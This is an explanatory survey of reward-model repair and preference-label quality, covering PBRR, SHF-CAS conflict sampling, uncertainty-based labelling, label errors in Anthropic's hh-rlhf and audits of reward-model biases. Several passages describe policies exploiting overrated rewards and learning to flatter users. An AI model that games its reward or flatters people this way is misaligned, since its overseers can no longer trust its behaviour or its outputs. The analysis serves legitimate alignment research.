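The theorem requires comparisons that cover every run either policy could produce, training that always finds the best policy for the repaired reward, and penalties that fade to zero. In the simulations, the labels contained random errors and depended on total reward instead of shortfall, and PPO may miss the best policy. The theorem also does not show whether the policy ever settles. Even where it holds, it guarantees little if the reference policy is random, although PBRR did far better in practice than the theorem guarantees.

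### Longer training and simulated labels

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also froze the repaired rewards and trained new policies on them from different random starts. The new policies did nearly as well as the originals. Training them for longer than during the repair changed little in traffic and improved the pandemic policy. In the insulin simulation, much longer training eventually made the policy worse.

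PBRR corrects behaviour that a policy reaches within one round's training time. A policy that trains for longer may reach behaviour that the reward overrates and nobody has compared, a weakness similar to that of the frozen reward models on Atari. PBRR's researchers suggest training any new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. A developer who wants to train for longer would need further rounds of comparisons at the new length.

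The simulated labels may make PBRR look better than it would with people. For each pair, a program drew a label at random, with probabilities computed from the true reward by the Bradley-Terry formula. Its mistakes were independent and mostly affected pairs of nearly equal quality. On the tomato grid, slightly noisier labels did no harm, but PBRR did worse when the researchers doubled the noise setting, which turns a pair labelled correctly 90% of the time into one labelled correctly 75% of the time.

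People can also make the same mistake repeatedly. Someone watching the highway might like the fast traffic and overlook the queue on the ramp, so their labels would support the loophole. If people judged the runs one by one and a program derived the pairwise labels, one misjudged pandemic run would bias 79 of them in the same direction.

The workload would also be large. Each pandemic run covers 192 simulated days, and at one minute per comparison, a single round of 6,241 comparisons would take about 104 hours. The researchers chose whole runs over short clips because earlier work had found that adding up rewards over a short clip predicts human judgements poorly, but a label for a whole run doesn't show which of its steps the correction should apply to.

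A follow-up study, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026), tries to make such comparisons easier. Language models first propose a few measurable features, such as the share of the population in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. A program then invents runs by choosing a total for each feature, and a labeller compares pairs of these runs that differ in at most two features. The labels determine the weights in a readable sum of the features, without any policy training or simulator runs.

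Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations, with either a program or a language model as the labeller. In the insulin task with health as the goal, the language model labelled pairs using a realistic written description of the goal. The learned reward's ranking of 500 simulated runs had a correlation of 0.85 with the true ranking, compared with 0.27 for a reward that a language model wrote directly from the same description. In the traffic task, with a goal that balances speed against safe distances, the method did worse than having a language model write the reward directly. The researchers didn't train policies on the learned rewards, and they left open whether people can sensibly judge invented runs, some of which could never happen.

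## Safety and helpfulness training: asking about answers on which two models disagree

PBRR used thousands of comparisons a round in the pandemic simulation. A chat model can write far more answers than people can judge, so a developer has to choose which ones to show them. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) proposes Selective Human-in-the-loop Feedback via Conflict-Aware Sampling (SHF-CAS), which selects answers to which the policy gives a high probability and the reward model gives a low score, or the reverse. In the paper's tests, policies trained this way did better than policies trained with the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen answers. But no people gave feedback in those tests, and the method can't find a mistake that both models make.

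### What a disagreement can mean

A policy gives a probability to every answer it could write, so it already ranks answers before a reward model scores them. Liu and colleagues treat reward training as a way to combine the knowledge in the policy and the reward model. The two may have complementary knowledge, where one has learned about a topic that the other hasn't, or shared ignorance, where neither has learned enough and the policy trains on scores that are little better than guesses. Liu and colleagues argue that strong disagreement between the models often marks shared ignorance, where feedback is most useful.

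Disagreement alone doesn't establish that both models are ignorant, since one of them may be right. The effect of training depends on which one.

| Conflict | If the reward model is right | If the reward model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Likely answer, low score | The policy drops a bad habit | The policy drops a good habit |
| Unlikely answer, high score | The policy learns a better answer | The policy learns to exploit the reward |

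When the reward model and the policy disagree about an answer, the reward model needs correcting only if it is wrong. Developers train on a reward model to change some of the policy's habits, so a good reward model will often disagree with the policy before that training. Labeling such a disagreement mostly confirms a score that was already right.

### Two measures of conflict

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to trick people into fighting in a war. The answer starts by going along with the request and then insists on informed consent. The policy gives the whole answer a log-probability of −288.25, and the answer's reward is −3.69. These numbers are on different scales, and neither means much without the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

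The Proxy-Policy Alignment Conflict Score (PACS) puts them on a common scale. For each prompt, it subtracts the mean from each number and divides by the standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{PACS}(x,y)=\left|\frac{r(x,y)-\mu_r}{\sigma_r}-\frac{\log\pi(y\mid x)-\mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi}\right|$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for the sampled answers, and $\mu_\pi$ and $\sigma_\pi$ are the same for the log-probabilities. The table shows an example with four invented answers.

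| Answer | Reward | Log-probability | Rescaled reward | Rescaled log-probability | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −50 | 1.34 | −1.34 | 2.68 |
| B | 1 | −20 | 0.45 | 1.34 | 0.89 |
| C | 0 | −30 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| D | −1 | −40 | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.89 |

Answer A has the highest reward and the lowest probability, so it has by far the largest conflict score.

The other measure, Kendall's tau, covers all the answers to a prompt. It is the number of pairs of answers that the two models order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. The models agree on the three pairs among B, C and D and disagree on the three pairs that include A, so tau is 0. A value of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. Liu and colleagues call this the Kendall-Tau Distance, which is confusing because a higher value means the models agree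 more.

Rescaling discards the size of the differences between rewards. Rewards of 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.01 would give the same four conflict scores as the rewards in the table, even though the reward model would barely distinguish between the answers. Liu and colleagues similarly noticed in their safety results that small disagreements over mostly safe answers still produced high conflict scores.

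Answer length also affects the measures of disagreement. The log-probability in the war example is a total over the whole answer, so it tends to be lower for longer answers. At an average of −2 per token (a word or part of a word), a 50-token answer has a log-probability of −100 and a 150-token answer has −300. A reward model that favours long answers will therefore disagree with the policy on many prompts. Labelling these disagreements helps if the reward model's preference is a bias, but it wastes labels if the longer answers are better.

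### From conflict scores to new labels

SHF-CAS starts with a policy, a reward model, a set of prompts and a budget for feedback. Each round runs as follows:

1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, eight in the main experiments.
2. The algorithm computes tau for the prompt and continues only if it is below a chosen threshold.
3. It computes PACS for each answer. If the mean is above another threshold, it selects the prompt with all its answers.
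4. If the selection exceeds the budget, it keeps the answers to the prompts with the highest mean PACS.
5. Labellers give feedback on the selected answers, and the developer fine-tunes the reward model on it.
6. The policy trains on the corrected reward model, using the full set of prompts.

The next round uses the new policy and the new reward model. The process stops when the budget runs out or no prompt passes both filters.

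The filters overlap a good deal. PACS compares rescaled rewards and log-probabilities, so the average of its square over a prompt's answers is $2-2\rho$, where $\rho$ is their correlation. The mean PACS can exceed 1.6, the highest threshold in the main results, only if $\rho$ is below −0.28. At that threshold, the algorithm selects prompts where the reward model tends to rank answers in the opposite order from the policy.

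Filtering on the mean can miss a single bad answer. Suppose the eight answers to a prompt have evenly spaced rewards and evenly spaced log-probabilities. The reward model and the policy rank seven of them in the same order, but the eighth has the highest reward and the lowest probability. Its PACS is 3.06, but the mean over all eight is 0.76, below every threshold in the main results. If the reward model overrates that answer, nobody will check it and the policy will learn to produce more answers like it. Selecting answers by their own PACS would catch it.

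The algorithm also can't flag an answer that the policy doesn't generate. If 1 in 200 of the policy's answers has a feature that the reward model overrates, a sample of eight includes such an answer only about 4% of the time.

### Gold rewards on safety and helpfulness

For the safety experiment, Liu and colleagues used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of 82,100 comparisons that records which of two answers is safer and sorts the harms into 19 categories. They fine-tuned the policy, Pythia-6.9B, on seven categories and trained a smaller reward model, Pythia-1B, on eight, with one category in common. Neither model trained on the remaining five or so. For helpfulness, they used Anthropic's public comparisons and gave each model a different 30% of the training data, with a 10% overlap in prompts.

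They ran one round with no limit on feedback and trained the policies with PPO. A stronger reward model gave the final answers their gold scores. Its safety score measures harmfulness, so lower is better. Plain PPO on the uncorrected reward model scored 3.92 on safety and −2.32 on helpfulness. RSO, an earlier method that filters sampled answers by the uncorrected reward model's scores, reached 2.84 and −1.02. The table shows the results with new feedback, including a comparison with equal numbers of randomly selected answers.

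| Task | PACS threshold | Random selection | SHF-CAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (lower is better) | 1.4 | 2.27 | 1.59 |
| | 1.5 | 2.29 | 1.60 |
| | 1.6 | −0.64 | −2.90 |
| Helpfulness (higher is better) | 1.0 | 0.22 | 2.33 |
| | 1.2 | 0.51 | 2.31 |
| | 1.5 | 1.03 | 3.36 |

SHF-CAS did better than random selection at every threshold. At the highest thresholds, random selection, which involves no targeting, achieved about two thirds of SHF-CAS's improvement over plain PPO on safety (4.56 of 6.82 points) and 59% on helpfulness (3.35 of 5.68).

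Results in the table hardly changed between the two lower thresholds on either task and then jumped, which doesn't support Liu and colleagues' claim that raising the threshold consistently improves alignment. A higher threshold also selects fewer answers, which they take as evidence that feedback matters where the models conflict. But the random group received equally few labels and also improved, by almost 3 points on safety between thresholds of 1.5 and 1.6. Fewer random labels shouldn't produce a better policy. The jump may come from variation between training runs, or from the reward model overfitting when it trains on more of these labels. The table has no error ranges to help decide between these explanations.

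They also measured PACS and tau between each trained policy and the gold reward, but some of these figures are hard to reconcile with the definitions, so the gold rewards are better evidence. On safety, SHF-CAS with the lowest threshold had an average PACS of 0.0003 and an average tau of 0.0019. A PACS so close to zero would mean that the two sets of rescaled scores nearly coincide, so tau should be close to 1. Perhaps positive and negative differences cancelled out in the averaging.

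### Who gave the feedback

Despite the method's name, all the feedback came from a reward model or GPT-4o. For safety, the labels came from beaver-7b-unified-cost, which its developers had trained on all of PKU-SafeRLHF. Liu and colleagues describe these labels as gold reward supervision, so the same model seems to have both labelled the answers and scored the final policies. If so, a policy could score well by learning that model's mistakes as well as its good judgements.

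In the runs with GPT-4o's labels, the labeller and the scorer were different models. At the highest thresholds, SHF-CAS scored −3.53 on safety, against −1.46 for random selection, and 3.31 on helpfulness, against 1.06. The advantage of targeting therefore doesn't depend on using the same model to label and score. On safety, GPT-4o's labels led to better gold rewards than the gold model's own labels. People might label these answers less reliably, since selecting for conflict may also select for prompts on which raters disagree.

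### Selecting by the reward model's uncertainty

SHF-CAS uses the policy to find doubtful scores. A more common approach, which dates back to the 2017 Atari experiments, is to request labels where the reward model's predictions are least certain. Liu and colleagues didn't compare the two.

A reward model's prediction can be uncertain because people disagree about the answers, or because its training data contained nothing like them. More labels help mainly in the second case. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, tried to isolate this second kind of uncertainty. They trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on 6,766 comparisons and added an output layer that estimates how far a new pair of answers lies from the training data. If the distance exceeds a threshold, a stronger and slower LLM judge, DeepSeek-R1, compares the answers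 instead. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on two benchmarks when the judge handled none, some or all of the pairs.

| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | None | Random pairs | Most uncertain pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 87.3 | 89.1 | 91.6 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 68.0 | 77.1 | 81.9 | 88.1 |

On RewardBench, sending the judge the most uncertain 42.5% of pairs gave 86% of the benefit of sending them all, compared with 36% when the pairs were chosen at random. The gains were smaller when the method was used to train policies. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, a policy trained without the judge won 28.1% of its comparisons. This rose to 29.8% when the judge handled the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs, and to 28.5% when it handled a similar share chosen at random. The method reduces calls to the judge but doesn't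 reduce the need for human labels. It also doesn't retrain the reward model on the judge's verdicts, although its developers suggest doing so.

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind also chose comparisons by uncertainty. Their policy wrote sixteen answers to each prompt, giving 120 possible pairs, and the algorithm requested a label for the pair on which the predictions of 100 small networks varied most. In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral".

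Choosing pairs by uncertainty accounts for only part of the tenfold saving in labels, because updating the models after every batch produced large gains even when the algorithm picked pairs at random.

### How many labels targeting saves

Targeted feedback can also correct labels that a machine has already made. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) use GPT-4o to label a whole dataset, then fit a reward model to its labels. They rank the answer pairs by the reward model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the rejected one. A large positive difference means the label fits the pattern of the others, so it is probably right. A small or negative difference suggests a mistake, and people label some of these pairs. If the difference is strongly negative, the program reverses the label without asking anyone.

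After several rounds, with human labels for 6% of Anthropic's comparisons, the reward model's accuracy was 89.6%, up from 74.7% for GPT-4o. On a dataset of summaries, human labels for 7% of the comparisons raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. Policies trained on the corrected labels won 58.1% and 62.3% of comparisons with the starting policy on the two datasets, respectively. Policies trained entirely on human labels won 55.7% and 60.2%, and those trained with the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs won 52.5% and 59.8%.

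Selection accounts for only part of the saving. The method also repeats human labels in the training data to give them more weight, and leaves out pairs whose machine labels look doubtful. Without these two steps, five rounds of targeted labels raised the reward model's accuracy on Anthropic's data only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. The paper describes the random baseline as simply mixing human and machine labels, so its weak results may be due as much to the missing steps as to the choice of pairs. An accuracy of 89.6% is also surprisingly high, given how often raters in similar projects disagree, so the labels in this test may have been more consistent than people's judgements usually are.

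Other work found that uncertainty is a poor guide to choosing which answers to label when the labels are for training a policy. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt and tried nine ways of picking two answers for an LLM judge to compare. They then trained policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. The starting policy scored an average of 0.506 across four benchmarks. Training on random pairs raised this score by 0.046, but training on the most uncertain pairs raised it by only 0.016.

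Their two best new rules, which added 0.127 and 0.120, selected pairs in which one answer was probably much better than the other, allowing for uncertainty in the predictions. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs did better than policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that clear differences in quality give a less noisy training signal than close calls. Reward models trained on the most uncertain pairs scored 0.019 higher on RewardBench 2 than those trained on random pairs, which is within the margin they treat as noise.

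Choosing comparisons selectively may also be no better than choosing them at random. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO, collecting new comparisons from the policy as it changed. Their selection rule picks prompts on which the policy's output is most uncertain, then pairs with the largest predicted difference in quality. It had no consistent advantage over random pairs, whether the labels came from reward models or from GPT-5 models, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B, whose performance on general benchmarks sometimes collapsed with random pairs.

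The two 2026 results conflict less than they appear to. Thirty different models produce answers of very different quality, so a rule that selects for large gaps can find real ones. Eight answers from one small policy probably differ less, with more of the predicted gap due to noise. SHF-CAS also samples from a single policy, which makes its margin over random selection more surprising. It may have done better because Liu and colleagues started with a reward model trained on no examples from most categories of harm, which left many mistakes for new labels to correct.

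### Mistakes that both models share

Conflict and uncertainty don't reveal errors that the models share. If the policy tends to flatter users and the reward model scores flattery highly, PACS is low and nobody reviews the answers. An ensemble of reward models has the same weakness. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the members sometimes had similar error patterns. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains this mathematically by splitting the judges' errors into a part they share and a part that differs between them. Averaging the judges cancels only the part that differs, which is also the only part that their disagreement measures.

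Models often make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. By a standard formula, ten judges with that correlation provide as much information as $10/(1+9\times0.21)\approx3.5$ independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate more strongly between models that are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture.

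Both models in the SHF-CAS experiments belong to the Pythia family, so they probably share some errors from their initial training. But Liu and colleagues deliberately fine-tuned them on mostly different data, which makes their other mistakes easier to find by comparing the two. If a company trained its policy and reward model on data from the same raters, the two models would share more errors, and SHF-CAS would find fewer of their mistakes.

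Training can also hide a conflict between the reward model and the policy by teaching the policy the reward model's error. Under the exact solution for policy training, each answer's log-probability rises by its reward divided by the penalty weight, plus a constant shared by all answers. With a weak penalty of 0.05, the log-probabilities of the four answers in the worked example become −10, 0, −30 and −60, leaving out the constant. Answer A's PACS falls from 2.68 to 0.69, the mean PACS falls from 1.34 to 0.44, and tau rises from 0 to 0.67. If the reward model was wrong about A, the policy now writes such answers far more often, but the scores no longer flag them.

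This matters for SHF-CAS because each new round measures conflict with the newly trained policy. A developer could avoid the problem by keeping the original policy and using its log-probabilities to check the new policy's answers. A would then still score 2.68.

Asking raters about answers on which two models disagree wouldn't help with errors the models shared from the start. A random sample can find those errors, as long as the raters don't make the same mistakes. If a shared preference for flattery makes the reward model misjudge 4% of pairs, a random sample of 500 pairs will include about 20 of them. A sample of 500 pairs on which the models disagree might include none, so it makes sense to spend part of any labelling budget on random pairs.

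## The Anthropic hh-rlhf dataset: telling reward model errors from label errors

Checking a random sample of comparisons can reveal a mistake that two models share, but only if the raters judge those comparisons correctly. When a reward model and a rater prefer different responses, either may be wrong. A developer should train the model further on the label if the model is wrong, but delete or reverse the label if the rater is. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2024) studied this problem on hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworker comparisons. A reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained on the dataset still disagreed with the recorded choice in 26% of the pairs.

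The dataset has 160,800 pairs of dialogues, and the two dialogues in each pair share most of their text. Revel and colleagues scored the dialogues with two OpenAssistant reward models. The earlier model was trained on three datasets about the quality of answers and summaries, and the later one on those three plus hh-rlhf, so comparing their scores shows the effect of adding hh-rlhf. GPT-4 Turbo then labelled every dialogue for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, are target features, which Anthropic wanted models to learn. The rest, such as eloquence and positive tone, are spoiler features, which a reward model may learn by accident.

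### Feature imprints

A feature's imprint is the number of points it adds to the reward. Revel and colleagues estimated it with a regression:

$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{k}\beta_k f_k(t) + \varepsilon$$

Here $t$ is one of the two dialogues in pair $i$, $f_k(t)$ is 1 if the dialogue has feature $k$ and 0 if not, $\beta_k$ is the imprint, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual. Both dialogues in a pair have the same constant $\alpha_i$, which absorbs the effect of their shared prompt. Only pairs whose dialogues differ in some feature affect the estimates.

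Training on hh-rlhf raised the reward model's imprint for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered its imprint for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the model after training predicts that 89% of people would prefer a harmless reply to an otherwise equal harmful one, and that 69% would prefer an eloquent reply to a plain one.

The eloquence imprint looks like a bias, but the regression isn't enough to confirm that it is one. Length is not among the 19 features, so longer replies could account for part of the effect. When Revel and colleagues had two smaller models label 1% of the data, labels for eloquence and tone were in some cases entirely uncorrelated between models.

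### Alignment resistance

Alignment resistance is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected dialogue above the chosen one. It fell from 43% for the earlier model to 26% for the later one. The table splits the pairs by how the two models scored them.

| Earlier model | Later model | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the label | Agreed | 48% | 86% |
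| Contradicted it | Agreed | 26% | 74% |
| Contradicted it | Contradicted it | 18% | 34% |
| Agreed with the label | Contradicted it | 8% | 47% |

The last two rows make up the 26% resistance. In the published abstract, Revel and colleagues say this figure applies to the parts of the dataset where LLM labellers disagreed with people, but in the paper they calculate it over all pairs. The last column covers the LLM labeller, GPT-4 Turbo, which also contradicted the label in 66% of the cases where both reward models did.

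This suggests that many of the contradicted labels are wrong, but the three models may share errors. The rule that turned GPT-4 Turbo's features into a preference also counts some good labels as mistakes. In the paper's decision table, a helpful but harmful reply beats a harmless but unhelpful one, although the text describes the opposite rule. If a user asks for help with a burglary and the crowdworker prefers the refusal, the table's rule counts that label as a mistake.

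GPT-4 Turbo also found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of the pairs, so the agreement rates cover only the other 27%. Revel and colleagues read some of the pairs themselves and often couldn't tell the replies apart. The reward model gave the two dialogues similar scores, so a tiny change could reverse which one scored higher. Resistance was more likely when the rejected reply was eloquent or harmless, or when the chosen one was sexually explicit or manipulative.

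Without further evidence, we can't tell how much of the 26% disagreement comes from model errors and how much from label errors. Suppose a label is wrong with probability $e$ and the reward model is wrong with probability $m$, independently. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability $e(1-m) + m(1-e)$. The observed 26% could therefore come from perfect labels and a model that errs on 26% of pairs, a perfect model and labels that are wrong 26% of the time, or error rates of about 15% for both.

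People don't reproduce these labels well either. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 online participants judged pairs from hh-rlhf and agreed with the recorded label 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers 63% of the time. The reward model's 74% is higher than both, but it comes from pairs in the model's training data, and the model may have memorised some of their labels.

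### Robustness to small rewrites

The third measure better separates the reward model's errors from label errors. Revel and colleagues had Mistral 7B, a small open model, reword a random 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning. If the reward model ranks a pair differently after the rewording, one of its two rankings must be wrong whatever the label is, unless people care about the wording itself.

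Agreement with the labels fell from 74% to 71%. Sampling error on about 1,600 pairs is around 1 point, so the drop is probably real. Of the features tested, only tone had a significant effect. The odds of the model switching to contradict the label were 1.13 times higher when the chosen dialogue became less positive, and 1.12 times higher when the rejected one became more positive. These effects are small, since multiplying the odds by 1.13 raises a 10% chance to about 11%.

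### What the unclear pairs contain

Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, re-annotated a sample of hh-rlhf and gave annotators the extra options "both are good" and "both are bad". Of the disagreements among the new annotators, 37% came from how strictly they applied a standard, 29% from which standard they applied and 28% from the question being subjective. When one user asked for things to do in San Diego, one reply suggested Legoland and the zoo and the other suggested shopping and craft beer, and choosing either would not be an error.

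Plain mislabelling accounted for only 2% of these cases, but that doesn't mean it is rare in the dataset. Yeh and colleagues define it as a label that their annotators could argue was clearly wrong, and annotators would mostly agree with each other about such a pair. In one example, a user who had been told about board games asked for other date ideas, and the crowdworker chose a reply offering more board games over one suggesting dancing, hiking and cooking together.

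Of the pairs in which the annotators judged both replies bad, 39% had harmful advice in both replies and 36% had false or irrelevant content in both. The original crowdworkers still had to choose one reply from each of these pairs.

Estimates of how many labels are wrong vary with the method. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) classifies most of the 10% of pairs with the lowest reward gaps as mislabelled. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the label noise in hh-rlhf at 38.97%. Xu and colleagues, who developed RLTHF, reversed the 25% of hh-rlhf labels that disagreed with a reward model, then used the result as ground truth in all their experiments. This probably explains why their targeted labels brought a reward model to a surprising 89.6% accuracy, since another reward model had already been used to reverse the labels that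 such models have trouble predicting.

### Removing or reversing suspect labels

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 ways of cleaning preference data. The most consistent method flags a pair if more than half of six public reward models score the rejected response higher. Yeh and Li either removed the flagged pairs or reversed their labels, used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the cleaned data, and scored its answers with a separate reward model.

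| Dataset | No cleaning | Flagged pairs removed | Flagged labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing flagged pairs worked better than reversing their labels on all four datasets. Yeh and Li read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had a vague prompt and two poor answers. Reversing the label doesn't make either answer good. Reversal beat training on the uncleaned data only on hh-rlhf, perhaps because more of its flagged labels are plain mistakes.

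These results are biased towards answers that reward models already score highly. If the six voters and the scoring model all overrate long answers, cleaning will remove the labels that favour short ones and the score will go up. Yeh and Li note that there is no set of true labels to check the cleaning against.

Held-out accuracy can miss label errors. Wu swapped labels in hh-rlhf at random and trained small reward models on the result. For one model, the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses halved once 16% of the labels were wrong, but accuracy stayed above 61% even with 30% wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps did far more damage than swapping them on the 30% with the largest. People are also likely to be least sure of their choice on these small-gap pairs.

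### Reading the preferences directly

SEAL needs a list of features in advance and a reward model to test. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a method (WIMHF) that needs neither. It works in three steps:

1. A program converts both responses in a pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes data with a few features at a time, learns 32 features of these differences. About four are active in any one pair.
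2. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words. Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard descriptions that don't match the feature.
3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature affects the chance of winning, allowing for the difference in length.

Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. On average, the features captured 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing. On hh-rlhf they captured only 30%, so these descriptions leave out most of what a reward model learns from that dataset.

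Some of the preferences they found are ones a developer might not want:

- In hh-rlhf, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered a response's win rate by 14 points. A reward model could learn from this that an assistant should never admit doubt.
- On LMArena, a public site where people vote between chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points. Where the feature was strong, the refusals were mostly correct responses to toxic requests, and the winning answers were often unsafe.
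- In Community Alignment, a dataset about values, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points. Most of the annotators were politically centre or left. The likely reason is that sustainability had little to do with the questions.

Even if all the sustainability votes are sound, a reward model could wrongly learn to penalize the topic where it matters. A reward model that learned to penalize refusals, however, would be reproducing the voters' choices. In hh-rlhf, raters preferred refusals to help with violent or illegal requests, so mixing the two datasets trains the reward model on contradictory preferences.

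To repair the LMArena data, Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of up to 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. The data came from two releases with roughly 240,000 comparisons before filtering. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the relabeled data. Its score on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%), and its other scores didn't change significantly. They didn't train a policy with this reward model.

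They didn't test removing the pairs either, but arithmetic suggests that removal would have done less. Suppose 1,000 pairs compare a refusal with a harmful answer, the harmful answer won 800, and the replies don't otherwise differ. The fitted score gap is $\log(800/200) \approx 1.4$ in favour of the harmful answer. Removing 600 of those 800 pairs leaves 200 votes on each side and a gap of zero. Reversing the same 600 gives a gap of 1.4 in favour of refusing. But a mistaken reversal does twice the harm of a mistaken removal, so reversal suits cases like this one, where the developer knows which answer should win.

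### Who decides which preferences count

More votes from the same people wouldn't have corrected LMArena's preference against refusals. A reward model trained on ten times as many votes would learn that preference with more certainty, and the same voters would mostly give disputed pairs the same labels if asked again.

The voters' preference may be legitimate, since they chose the answer that provided what they asked for, and chatbots do sometimes refuse harmless requests. This argument is stronger for the 16% of pairs in which the refusal feature appears than for the 1,000 pairs that Movva and colleagues reversed, where the feature mostly marked refusals of toxic requests. Even for those 1,000, the higher safety score shows that the reward model moved towards the benchmark's standard for when to refuse, not that the voters had misjudged what they wanted. Reversing the same labels also changed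 a recalculated LMArena ranking, in which 16 of 30 chatbots moved by at least 50 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

A developer makes part of this decision when hiring raters. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined 2,885 comparisons on which two crowdworkers agreed with each other and two experts agreed with each other. The crowdworkers and experts chose opposite winners in 9.2% of them. Three LLM judges agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points, so using an LLM judge to settle a disputed label may favor the crowdworkers' choice.

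A reward model can fit some preferences to each person, so no annotator's preference has to override another's. The most divisive feature in Community Alignment was whether an answer used paragraphs or lists. Most annotators favoured lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. They learned a separate weight for each person on this feature but did not personalize political features. Personalizing with 16 of a person's conversations raised the measure of how well the model predicted that person's other choices by about 1 point.

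Raters could also correct what a model infers from their choices. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) showed people short statements about what each choice implied, such as that they like emotionally deep films, and let them remove or change the ones they rejected. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, these edits improved predictions of later choices, and participants preferred the resulting profiles.

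The method depends on people noticing a wrong statement. In Wu's study, participants sometimes saw the reply they had rejected presented as their choice, and did not object in 91% of 200 such swaps. Editing also can't settle a case like the burglary, where the user may stand by the preference and the harm falls on someone who took no part in the comparison.

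## Skywork and OpenAI reward models: describing learned preferences in words

The audits of hh-rlhf started from labelled comparisons, which outsiders often don't have. Two audits published in 2026 need only a reward model's scores, and both describe its preferences in plain English. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, search for features that raise a response's reward while making the response worse. ARGO, a method that Sodhi and colleagues developed at OpenAI, writes a rubric, or list of grading criteria, that reproduces the reward model's choices. Both audits use an LLM judge instead of a person to read the responses, so they can miss a bias that the judge shares.

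### Bias strength and judge win rate

Wang and colleagues test one attribute at a time, meaning any feature of a response that a sentence can describe. To test attribute $A$, a language model rewrites responses so that they have the attribute and otherwise change as little as possible, which produces counterfactual pairs. The bias strength is the average difference in reward $r$ between the two versions, taken over prompts $x$ and pairs $i$:

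$$R(A)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[r(x,y^{i}_{A=1})-r(x,y^{i}_{A=0})\big]$$

The judge win rate uses the same pairs:

$$J(A)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\; j(x,y^{i}_{A=1},y^{i}_{A=0})$$

Here $j$ is 1 if the LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the attribute, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The attribute counts as a bias if $R(A)>0$ and $J(A)<0.5$.

This definition excludes some preferences that a policy could exploit. Ending a Python debugging answer with "Hope this helps!" raised its reward by about 0.9, though the judge had no preference either way. A policy could still learn to end every answer like that, much as ChatGPT picked up a habit of mentioning goblins.

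### The search loop

The reward model under test was Skywork-V2-8B, an open model that topped RewardBench 2 at the time. Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics, such as requests for a how-to guide and questions about made-up events, and had language models turn each one into a set of user prompts. They then ran a separate search for each topic:

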